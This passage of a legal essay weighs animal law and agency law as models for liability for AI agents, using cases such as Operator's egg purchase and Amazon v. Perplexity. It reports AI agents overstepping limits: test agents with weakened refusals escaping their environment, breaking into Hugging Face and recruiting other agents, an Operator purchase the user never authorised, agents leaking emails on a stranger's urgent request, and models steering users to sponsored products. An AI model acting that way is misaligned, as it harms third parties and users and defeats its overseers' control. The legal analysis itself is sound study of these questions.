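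In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) compares AI agents to animals and argues for strict liability. He addresses cases where an AI agent commits a crime its user never asked for, so nobody has the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires. He suggests adapting the UK's Animals Act 1971 to treat the user as the agent's keeper. The user would be responsible for the harm if they knew the agent was dangerous, for instance because it lacked safeguards, and then lost control of it.

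### Tigers, dogs and sheepdogs

Schaerer and colleagues could derive a negligence rule from animals, and Krook a strict one, because animal law contains both.

The strictest rule applies to wild animals. In common-law countries, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage or gentle the tiger. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The English judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants are dangerous as a species.

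Keepers of domestic animals are traditionally strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency. This is often called the "one free bite" rule, although a dog can also reveal the tendency by lunging at visitors. If the keeper did not know, the victim usually has to prove negligence. New York's highest court ruled out even negligence claims in 2006 and did not allow them for dog attacks until 2025.

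Many American states have replaced the traditional rule for dogs. California's statute makes the owner liable for a bite in a public place, or on private property where the victim had a right to be, even if the dog had never shown signs of being vicious.

The Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, keeps the distinction between dangerous and other species. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. For other species, the claimant must show that the animal was likely to cause this kind of damage, or that any such damage was likely to be severe. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances, and the keeper must have known of the characteristic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses panicked, broke out of their field and collided with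 a car. Although the fencing had been adequate, the House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two, because horses are known to bolt when terrified.

Krook combines the two parts of the Act when he asks whether the species is dangerous and whether the keeper knew it. But the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, cannot plead ignorance. Krook concedes that under his proposal a user might escape liability because the AI agent had never misbehaved before. Legislators could avoid that result by copying the rule for dangerous species instead.

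Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper strictly liable if the animal kills or injures someone or damages a thing. But if a domestic animal serves the keeper's profession, business or livelihood, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. This defence covers a shepherd's sheepdog but not a pet dog. Applied to AI, this rule would favour companies by giving the defence to a firm that ran an AI agent for profit but not to a hobbyist who ran the same software at home.

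The gap between the two kinds of liability may be narrower in court. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), countries that dislike strict liability, such as England, stretch the duty of care so far that liability becomes almost inevitable. This does not describe English animal law well, because Parliament chose strict liability there. But the paper's claim suggests that the burden of proof may matter as much as the liability standard, especially when the company being sued holds the logs and the model.

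If a court treats an AI agent as an animal, whether the agent's keeper is strictly liable still depends on which animal the agent resembles and which country's law applies.

### The Hugging Face attack as an escape

OpenAI was clearly the keeper, since it built, owned and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under the Animals Act, a person who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes over, so an escape does not end the keeper's responsibility. With a commercial AI agent, it would be less clear who the keeper is. Krook chooses the user. Anat Lior, whose argument for the employer's rule rests on who could control the system, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She would also hold companies that host or deploy the models partly responsible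 when their choices contribute to the harm.

A court would then have to decide whether the agents were more like tigers or dogs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had run the tests without its usual filters and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. A judge could reasonably compare models in that condition to a dangerous species. OpenAI would then be liable even if it had built its test environment well, and it could not defend itself by showing that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

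If the agents were more like dogs, the outcome would depend on what OpenAI knew before the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. Agents gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI says its leaders missed the significance of what one team saw in late May. That would be a weak defence under the Animals Act, because a keeper is treated as knowing whatever an employee in charge of the animal knew. OpenAI would have to argue that the team was not in charge of the agents.

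OpenAI could also argue that the earlier incidents showed only that its agents might reach the internet, not that they might break into another company, just as a dog that digs under fences does not necessarily bite. But OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, and a kennel that trains guard dogs should expect an escaped one to bite. California's complaint similarly calls the attack foreseeable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another escape, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where developers share code. That incident would count against OpenAI only if it happened before the July tests.

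Under the German rule, OpenAI would have to show that its models were working animals and that it had supervised them carefully. It could point to the isolated test environment, but it would struggle to explain why it restarted the tests within days of a security incident. The exception also covers only domestic animals, so the company would have to persuade a judge that a model built to hack is more like a domestic animal than a wild one.

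The type of loss is a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face, which lost control of data and credentials. Section 833 covers injuries and damage to physical things, and American strict liability for animals covers physical harm. The old rule about straying livestock looks more promising but applies only to intrusions on land. It makes a farmer strictly liable for the damage when cattle wander onto a neighbour's land, even if the cattle are harmless. The California Supreme Court declined to treat a server as land in *Intel v. Hamidi*.

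English law might fill the gap with trespass to goods. The UK Human Rights Blog cites a 2026 judgment that held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But Saudi Arabia acted deliberately, and no English court has yet decided a case about unintended intrusion into someone's data.

### Blasting and Weil's proposal

American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The test concerns what a company does, so a court can apply it without deciding what an AI agent resembles.

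The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". His main objection to negligence law is that courts applying it consider too narrow a question. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI developor had run the usual safety tests, but not whether it was reasonable to release a system that nobody fully understood. Weil thinks the usual precautions may not be enough because AI safety is still an unsolved technical problem.

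*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Keith Porcaro, 2026) applied the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities to OpenAI's attack within days of the company's admission. Porcaro would make the company hosting a model and the model's user jointly liable for harm from testing or using it, so that jurors would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a fast-moving field. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm, so Hugging Face would face the same obstacle as under animal law.

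OpenAI could also argue that reasonable care would have removed the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the shipper because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak. OpenAI has described its incident as evidence of what AI agents can do "without proper safeguards". If it relied on that description to avoid strict liability, it would come close to conceding negligence.

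Common use is a further difficulty, since ordinary businesses now run AI agents every day. Weil's category in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is narrower, covering only systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". He suggests that state legislatures could impose the rule if courts don't. Few organisations weaken a model's refusals and then test how well it can hack, so OpenAI's evaluation would fit the category better than a shop's customer-service bot. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) draws the line at systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. It would restore fault-based liability for systems that are provably safe or carry a negligible risk, an exception somewhat like the German one for working animals.

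English judges are less likely to create such a rule. The UK Human Rights Blog says there is a case for one, because a claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. But it says negligence and trespass to goods will probably cover most incidents.

Strict liability alone would not make a company take full account of a disaster that would cost more than it could pay. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident reveals the risk of a much larger one. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. The awards could together reflect a catastrophe costing $10 trillion if there are 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, but only $100 billion if there are ten. Weil accepts that his method works poorly if such accidents are rare.

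OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", so it looks like the type of case Weil has in mind. But American constitutional law makes a very large punitive award doubtful. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using them to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Hugging Face's own losses seem modest, and most of the danger was to other people. A statute could instead impose a civil penalty payable to the state.

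*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model and reaches a different answer. It proposes making AI developers strictly liable for defined catastrophes, protecting other companies from claims, and capping total liability so that insurers could cover it. It argues that, above a certain amount, more liability would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent catastrophes, and a cap gives developers less reason to worry about damage above it.

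### Cages, licences and bite records

Animal law relies heavily on confinement. Under Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a private keeper needs liability insurance and a licence from the local council, which sets conditions on where and how the animal lives. Owners can keep a dog of a banned breed under an exemption only if they register it, insure it and muzzle it in public.

A similar system for AI would require a developer to get a licence before running a model with dangerous abilities, register the model and test its enclosure. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, describes his proposal to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it has been building more isolated test environments with less internet access since the attack.

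The keeper's duties can also grow after each incident. In California, the owner of a dog that has bitten someone must take reasonable steps to remove the danger. After a second bite, any person or a public prosecutor can ask a court to check whether the owner has changed how the dog is kept, and the judge can order the dog removed or destroyed.

For AI agents, this approach would need a reliable record of harmful incidents, the equivalent of a dog's bites. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of cases across the major companies. If a duty increases with each incident, regulators don't have to predict which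 models will misbehave. But this approach accepts a first incident, which is harder to tolerate from software that can enter another company's servers than from a small dog.

The comparison offers little guidance on delegation, such as whether an AI agent has authority to sign a contract or may pass its work to another agent. A shepherd decides where a sheepdog may run, but these questions don't arise with dogs.

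### How AI agents differ from animals

Dogs can learn commands, but unlike OpenAI's agents, they cannot read a policy or explain why they are breaking it. An online discussion of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, quotes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and decided not to take part. These abilities make an AI agent look less like an innocent animal, but they do not remove the keeper's liability, which depends on who keeps the animal, regardless of how much it understands. An AI company can train its agents to refuse such activity, and strict liability would give it a financial reason to do so.

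Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio raised a different objection in 2018. They argued that robots are entirely human-made, by people who understand their circuits and write their software, whereas an animal's owner only trains a natural creature. They preferred to treat robots as manufactured products. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher replied that no individual fully understands a robot built by a large team, that some software is opaque even to its makers, and that breeders have shaped domestic animals for generations.

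Modern AI strengthens Danaher's reply about opacity, because training produces behaviour that no programmer wrote. But developers also have more influence over that behaviour than he allowed for. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced them. A pet owner rarely has that much influence on a dog's bad habits, so the animal rule may be too lenient for a developer.

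Danaher also points to a limit on controlling animals that may not apply to AI. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law does not require owners to fit such devices, probably because people would consider it cruel. Unless AI agents have moral status too, the law could require much closer control from their keepers, including a way to shut them down remotely.

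A breeder who sells a puppy normally has no further control over it, but an AI developer may keep changing a model after customers start using it. Treating the customer as the only keeper would then leave out the developer, which has the most power to correct the model's behaviour. Legislators could treat both as keepers and divide the cost of any harm according to what each controlled. They would also need to decide whether a model's record still counts after an update, because years of good behaviour by one version are weak evidence of how the next will behave.

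Copies of an AI agent cause less trouble for liability than for insurance. The keeper of a herd pays for all the damage it does, and OpenAI could pay for the damage done by hundreds of agents in the same way. Insurers can cover dog bites cheaply because a bite in one town does not make dogs in other towns more likely to bite. A fault in a widely used AI model could appear in thousands of copies in the same week, so an insurer that priced this risk like dog bites could run out of money.

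## AI as a legal agent

Unlike animal law, agency law has rules on contracts and delegation. It governs people who deal with outsiders on someone else's behalf, such as a broker selling a house or a buyer ordering stock for a shop. It determines how far their authority extends and who pays when they exceed it.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers both use the word "agent", which makes the comparison between AI agents and legal agents look more natural than it is. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to do best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and already knows. A chess program fits this definition, but it has not agreed to act on anyone's behalf, as a legal agent does.

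The Restatement (Third) of Agency, by contrast, requires a legal agent to consent to the role and accept the principal's control. Desai and Riedl note that the textbook definition also leaves out the third parties an agent deals with. Much of agency law exists to protect them, because few people would trade with an agent whose principal could disown any bargain that turned out badly.

### Authority and duties

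A person can become a legal agent without signing anything or being paid. But the principal must keep the right to control the agent's work, including the right to check it, give new instructions and end the relationship.

Actual authority covers whatever the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It includes implied authority over details that the principal left open. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. She probably had authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) says that if the boss had set a limit of $100, she might have to pay the extra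 $50 herself.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. If a shop tells its supplier that Ann is its buyer, but privately forbids her to spend more than £500, the supplier can still enforce her order for £800. The shop must then try to recover the money from Ann. Apparent authority has to come from something the principal, here the shop, did, so Ann cannot create it just by claiming to be the shop's buyer.

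A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which is called ratification. A principal who learns the facts and keeps the goods has usually ratified the purchase. If a deal is neither authorised nor ratified, the principal owes nothing, and the supplier can sue the legal agent for claiming authority she did not have. A legal agent who conceals that she has a principal becomes a party to the contract herself, which gives her a good reason to disclose the principal.

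A legal agent owes the principal several duties. Loyalty means acting only for the principal's benefit, so an agent who buys 100 widgets for $9,000 cannot bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. Care means working as competently as others who do that kind of work. Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given. Disclosure means telling the principal about facts that matter to the task. A legal agent who breaches these duties may have to pay compensation and hand over any profit.

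### Electronic agents in contract law

A comment in the Restatement says that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unanticipated ways. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. One reason is that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that current AI agents cannot genuinely agree.

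The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 gave American online shops a rule for sales that no employee sees. It is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which appears in West Virginia's code as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they know, or have reason to know, will complete the deal.

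The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, despite its name, and made its user responsible for the results because it has no will of its own. But they foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt the definition. American contract law has therefore called software an "agent" for a quarter of a century without applying agency law to it.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) avoids the word "agent". UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws have no force until a legislature enacts them. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the model law attributes each action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 makes an exception when the user could not reasonably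 have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are now drafting standard clauses for businesses that contract in this way (2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

When both sides of a contract use software, a court asking whether one side knew of the other's mistake has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore trading platform let B2C2's program sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that the contracts were valid. It looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake of this kind. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but when an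 AI agent devises its own tactics, the programmer's state of mind months earlier may reveal very little.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites on his behalf. He asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without checking with him, for $31.43 including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai use the purchase to illustrate what they call the "errant tool problem", in which an AI agent goes beyond the user's wishes.

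If Operator was Fowler's tool, Fowler bears the loss. The seller received an order from his account with a valid card, and under section 14 Fowler need not have known about it. The 1999 Act lets a person undo an order they placed by mistake through a seller's machine, if the machine gave them no chance to correct it. But Operator made this mistake, and the rule does not protect a buyer who has eaten the eggs. The Model Law would also bind Fowler, unless the seller should have realised something was wrong. Eggs were scarce and expensive that winter because of bird flu, so one costly dozen would not have looked suspicious, though an order for a thousand dozen might have.

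Fowler would have a better argument if Operator were his legal agent. He had asked it to find eggs, not to buy them, so it had no actual authority to buy any. If he had told it to buy some, the limits would be less clear. Riedl and Desai suggest that a shopper has implied authority to get the best price, but during a shortage the shopper also has to weigh the price against going without a staple food.

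The seller would then argue that Operator had apparent authority because Fowler had given it access to his account and card. The doctrine fits poorly if the seller thought Fowler himself was clicking, because it assumes that the seller believes it is dealing with someone's legal agent. A court might reach the same result by holding that Fowler had carelessly created a false impression. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting sellers verify an AI agent's authority digitally so that they need not rely on appearances.

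If the seller won against Fowler, he would have to pay and would have a claim against Operator. If the seller lost, it would have a claim against Operator instead. Neither could recover anything, because Operator has no money. The seller could still charge Fowler if he ate the eggs, since that would ratify the purchase.

If the shop instead ran the bot as an assistant on its own website, Fowler would be the individual dealing with an electronic agent. Under section 14, he would be bound only if he did something he had reason to know would complete the purchase. Asking for prices is not enough, so the shop would have to refund him and could ask for its eggs back.

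These results depend more on who was using the bot and what that person did than on whether the bot resembles a human shopper. They also leave out OpenAI, which said Operator should have asked for confirmation. Fowler would have to bring a claim against the company under its terms of service or for negligence, and few people would sue over $31.43.

### The Roman slave's peculium

Roman law could hold a master liable for deals made by his slave, who was not a legal person. Slaves could not own property, but many ran businesses with a peculium, a fund that the master let them manage. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two of the claims available to people who traded with these slaves. The master was liable for the full amount if he had ordered the deal, but only up to the fund's value if the slave had made it in the course of managing the fund.

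A modern equivalent of the peculium would be a prepaid account for each AI agent. If Fowler had put $20 into one, the seller could have recovered at most $20, unless Fowler had ordered the purchase himself. This protects users from very large losses and shifts the excess to sellers, who would want to see the balance before accepting an order. Roman slaves also had a strong reason to manage the peculium well, because they could often use it to buy their freedom. A spending limit caps what an AI agent can lose but doesn't give it a similar incentive to be careful.

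The peculium also covered trade, not wrongs such as theft. For those, a Roman master could normally either pay the victim or hand over the slave. Giving Hugging Face a copy of the model that attacked it would make little sense as compensation.

### Borrowing agency law by analogy

Scholars who borrow from agency law mostly accept that software is not a legal agent. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for problems that human and AI agents share, and does not examine how courts would apply it to AI. He suggests that the conflicting views could be reconciled by treating agency as a spectrum, on which the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

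Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms and look to engineers for ways to avoid them. They think technology already handles authority well. Programs often communicate through APIs, interfaces that accept only certain requests, so a shop's API can refuse an order over a set limit. A human legal agent who wants to exceed a limit faces only the threat of being sued later. But API limits did not cover Operator, because it shopped through web pages built for people, where the shop had no special interface for controlling it.

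Riedl and Desai find that computer science lacks a duty of loyalty. For example, an AI agent asked to buy an item for less than $500 might find it at $425 and $450, then buy the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user would get the item within budget and might never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent, in addition to the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless.

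In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin focus on the people AI harms. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Many legal rules depend on what a defendant meant to do, so a company could avoid liability by handing a task to software that has no intentions. They propose using objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies who use the program would be responsible.

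Desai and Riedl object that such language leads readers to attribute human abilities to software, though they accept that Ayres and Balkin are asking which humans should be responsible. Mukherjee and Chang propose a presumption of intent as a legal fiction. They would use an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care, and then trace the behaviour back to the people who shaped it. In the Hugging Face case, tracing the behaviour back to people would face the same difficulty as proving intent under the hacking statute.

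### Too many masters

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy between AI agents and legal agents fails. Agency law assumes that each legal agent answers to an identifiable principal. An AI agent's principal may be hard to identify, because one company may train the model, another may host it and a third may build the application before a user gives it instructions. These companies may also be able to change how the AI agent reasons, whereas clients can pressure a human broker but cannot change how she thinks.

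They also argue that AI agents cannot perform a legal agent's duties. For the duty of loyalty, they cite tests in which most of the 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can also redirect an AI agent, because it processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same way. In one experiment they describe, AI agents released 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. The duty of disclosure is also hard to meet, because an AI agent has no reliable insight into why it acted as it did.

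An earlier paper from the same group, *Agents Aren't Agents*, answers four common misconceptions:

- **"An AI agent is my legal agent."** Software has no legal personhood. If the user has a legal agent at all, it is the company that deploys the system.
- **"It is more loyal than a human because it has no self-interest."** It follows rules set by trainers, hosts and providers as well as by the user, so its loyalty is divided from the start.
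- **"Applying agency law would make it loyal."** People behave partly because they fear being sued. A model does not.
- **"It owes me the duties that a human would."** Parties can modify those duties by contract, and providers often use their terms of service to narrow users' remedies.

The paper illustrates its preferred approach with LitAI, an invented literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI itself is each author's legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does.

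The objection about divided control is hard to answer, but it matters less than it first appears that software cannot be sued. Children can be legal agents even though they usually have no money and cannot make most binding contracts for themselves, because the contract binds the principal. Software could bind a user in the same way, and under section 14 it already does. The user does lose a remedy against a disloyal legal agent, but a court could restore it by treating the provider in the way LitAI suggests.

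### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has considered whether an AI vendor can be its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He got none of the jobs and sued Workday for discrimination.

Workday had not employed Mobley or rejected him in its own name, but federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to proceed on that basis because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

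The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is the company, not its software. This avoids most of the objections to AI agents as legal agents, because Workday agreed to do the work and can pay damages. Treating the vendor as an agent also keeps employers and vendors from blaming each other for an automated decision. But Judge Lin's ruling only lets Mobley try to prove that Workday acted as an agent. Her reasoning also depends on how much of the decision the employer handed over, so a vendor could argue that its software sorted the applications and left the choice to a recruiter.

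### Amazon v. Perplexity

A principal's permission does not normally let a legal agent enter property when the owner has refused the agent entry. Amazon relied on a similar idea against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI agents out. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

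In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted the order against Perplexity described in the discussion of tools. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that continued access could be unlawful even if the customer had given permission. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

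The appeals court suspended the order and then, on 4 August 2026, set it aside. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) noted that the federal hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. He read "whoever" to mean a person, and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". He concluded that the customer was using the tool to enter Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers exchanged information with the customer's browser but never communicated directly with Amazon's. The claim under California's computer crime statute failed for the same reason.

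Each company described the Assistant in the way that suited it. Amazon emphasised its autonomy and quoted Perplexity's statement that it "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity called it "mere computer software" with no intent beyond the customer's instructions, and compared it to a browser that fills in an address automatically. Smith accepted the tool metaphor, but it could not settle the case by itself because both the customer and Perplexity had some control over the tool, so the route the data took mattered more. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, and he resolved any ambiguity against liability because the statute is mainly criminal.

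Under the ruling, Perplexity needs no permission of its own if the customer is the one entering, so the ruling doesn't establish that a customer's permission defeats a website's ban. Smith left open whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant, and whether Amazon could sue in tort. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so it could forbid customers to use AI agents and act against those who do. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

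### Did OpenAI's agents have authority?

The Perplexity ruling offers OpenAI little protection over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was using the agents itself, with no customer involved. OpenAI would fare better if a court treated the agents as legal agents and applied the rules on authority.

The agents had no actual authority to enter Hugging Face's systems. Some recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their work, so they could hardly have believed that OpenAI wanted it. They had no apparent authority either, because OpenAI had done nothing to make Hugging Face think they were acting on OpenAI's behalf. The stolen credentials did not create apparent authority, since they came from Hugging Face. OpenAI also did not ratify the attack, which it has condemned.

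Under the rules on delegation, a legal agent can appoint helpers for the principal only if the principal has allowed it. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, so the agent that issued many of the assignments on the message board had no power to recruit others on OpenAI's behalf. A person who did the same would be responsible for the recruits, but software can't be held responsible, so nobody would be.

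Agency law also attributes a legal agent's knowledge to the principal, which would help the nonprofit suing OpenAI. An exception applies when the legal agent acts against the principal purely for its own or someone else's purposes. A court applying this exception would have to decide whose purposes the agents were serving, which is also the dispute under the frolic rule. But the court would first have to accept that software can be a legal agent, which the Restatement rejects.

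Authority rules mainly decide who is bound by a bargain, and Hugging Face never made one. When a legal agent injures a stranger, the stranger can rely on the employer's rule if the legal agent is also an employee, or can sue the principal for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian discuss claims for negligent selection and negligent supervision, and suggest that supervision is the more likely basis once an AI agent starts choosing other AI agents for parts of a task. Hugging Face could point to the models' weakened refusals and to the warning signs that OpenAI missed. It could do so without persuading a court that the agents were legal agents or had any authority.

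## Rules for supervising and delegating to AI agents

Before a company deploys an AI agent, it has to decide who will supervise the agent and what the agent may do without approval. Regulators have written mostly about supervision, and their wording often reveals which metaphor they had in mind. Engineers have done most of the work on permissions, and they were limiting what programs can do long before AI agents existed.

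### The wording of four supervision rules

The European Union's AI Act treats AI mainly as a product. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component of a lift. Article 14 requires the provider (roughly, the developer) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist trusting it too much, reverse its output, and halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", wording that fits a machine better than an employee.

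The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the "instructions for use accompanying the systems". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority". This last requirement is a form of personnel management, applied to the human overseers rather than the AI.

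Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products, such as lifts. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation includes AI agents in a list of codes for the bodies that will certify systems, under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", but sets no separate oversight rules for them.

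The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), "Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools", relies partly on Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which make senior lawyers responsible for supervising junior lawyers and other staff. Under Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The opinion applies these rules mainly to people who use AI. A firm needs a policy on permitted uses, training for its staff, and checks on how the vendor handles confidential information. How closely a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion therefore draws on the duty to supervise staff but still calls the software a tool, and its text does not tell lawyers to manage a chatbot like a trainee.

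The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, also had a rule about supervising people. Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise "the activities of each associated person", and software is not an associated person. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual report of December 2025. In the relevant chapter, *GenAI*, FINRA applies its rules to AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool", and warns that AI agents may exceed "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", wording close to that of agency law.

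*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a blog post by FINRA executive Ruppert, added a third comparison. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates the post to 27 January 2026. Ruppert defines an agent as "someone who is authorized to act on behalf of a person or organization", but adds that AI agents are clearly not people. He contrasts them with "human employees", arguing that AI agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes.

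The post created no new requirements, though InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described clear limits on authority and strong logging as emerging baseline expectations. FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

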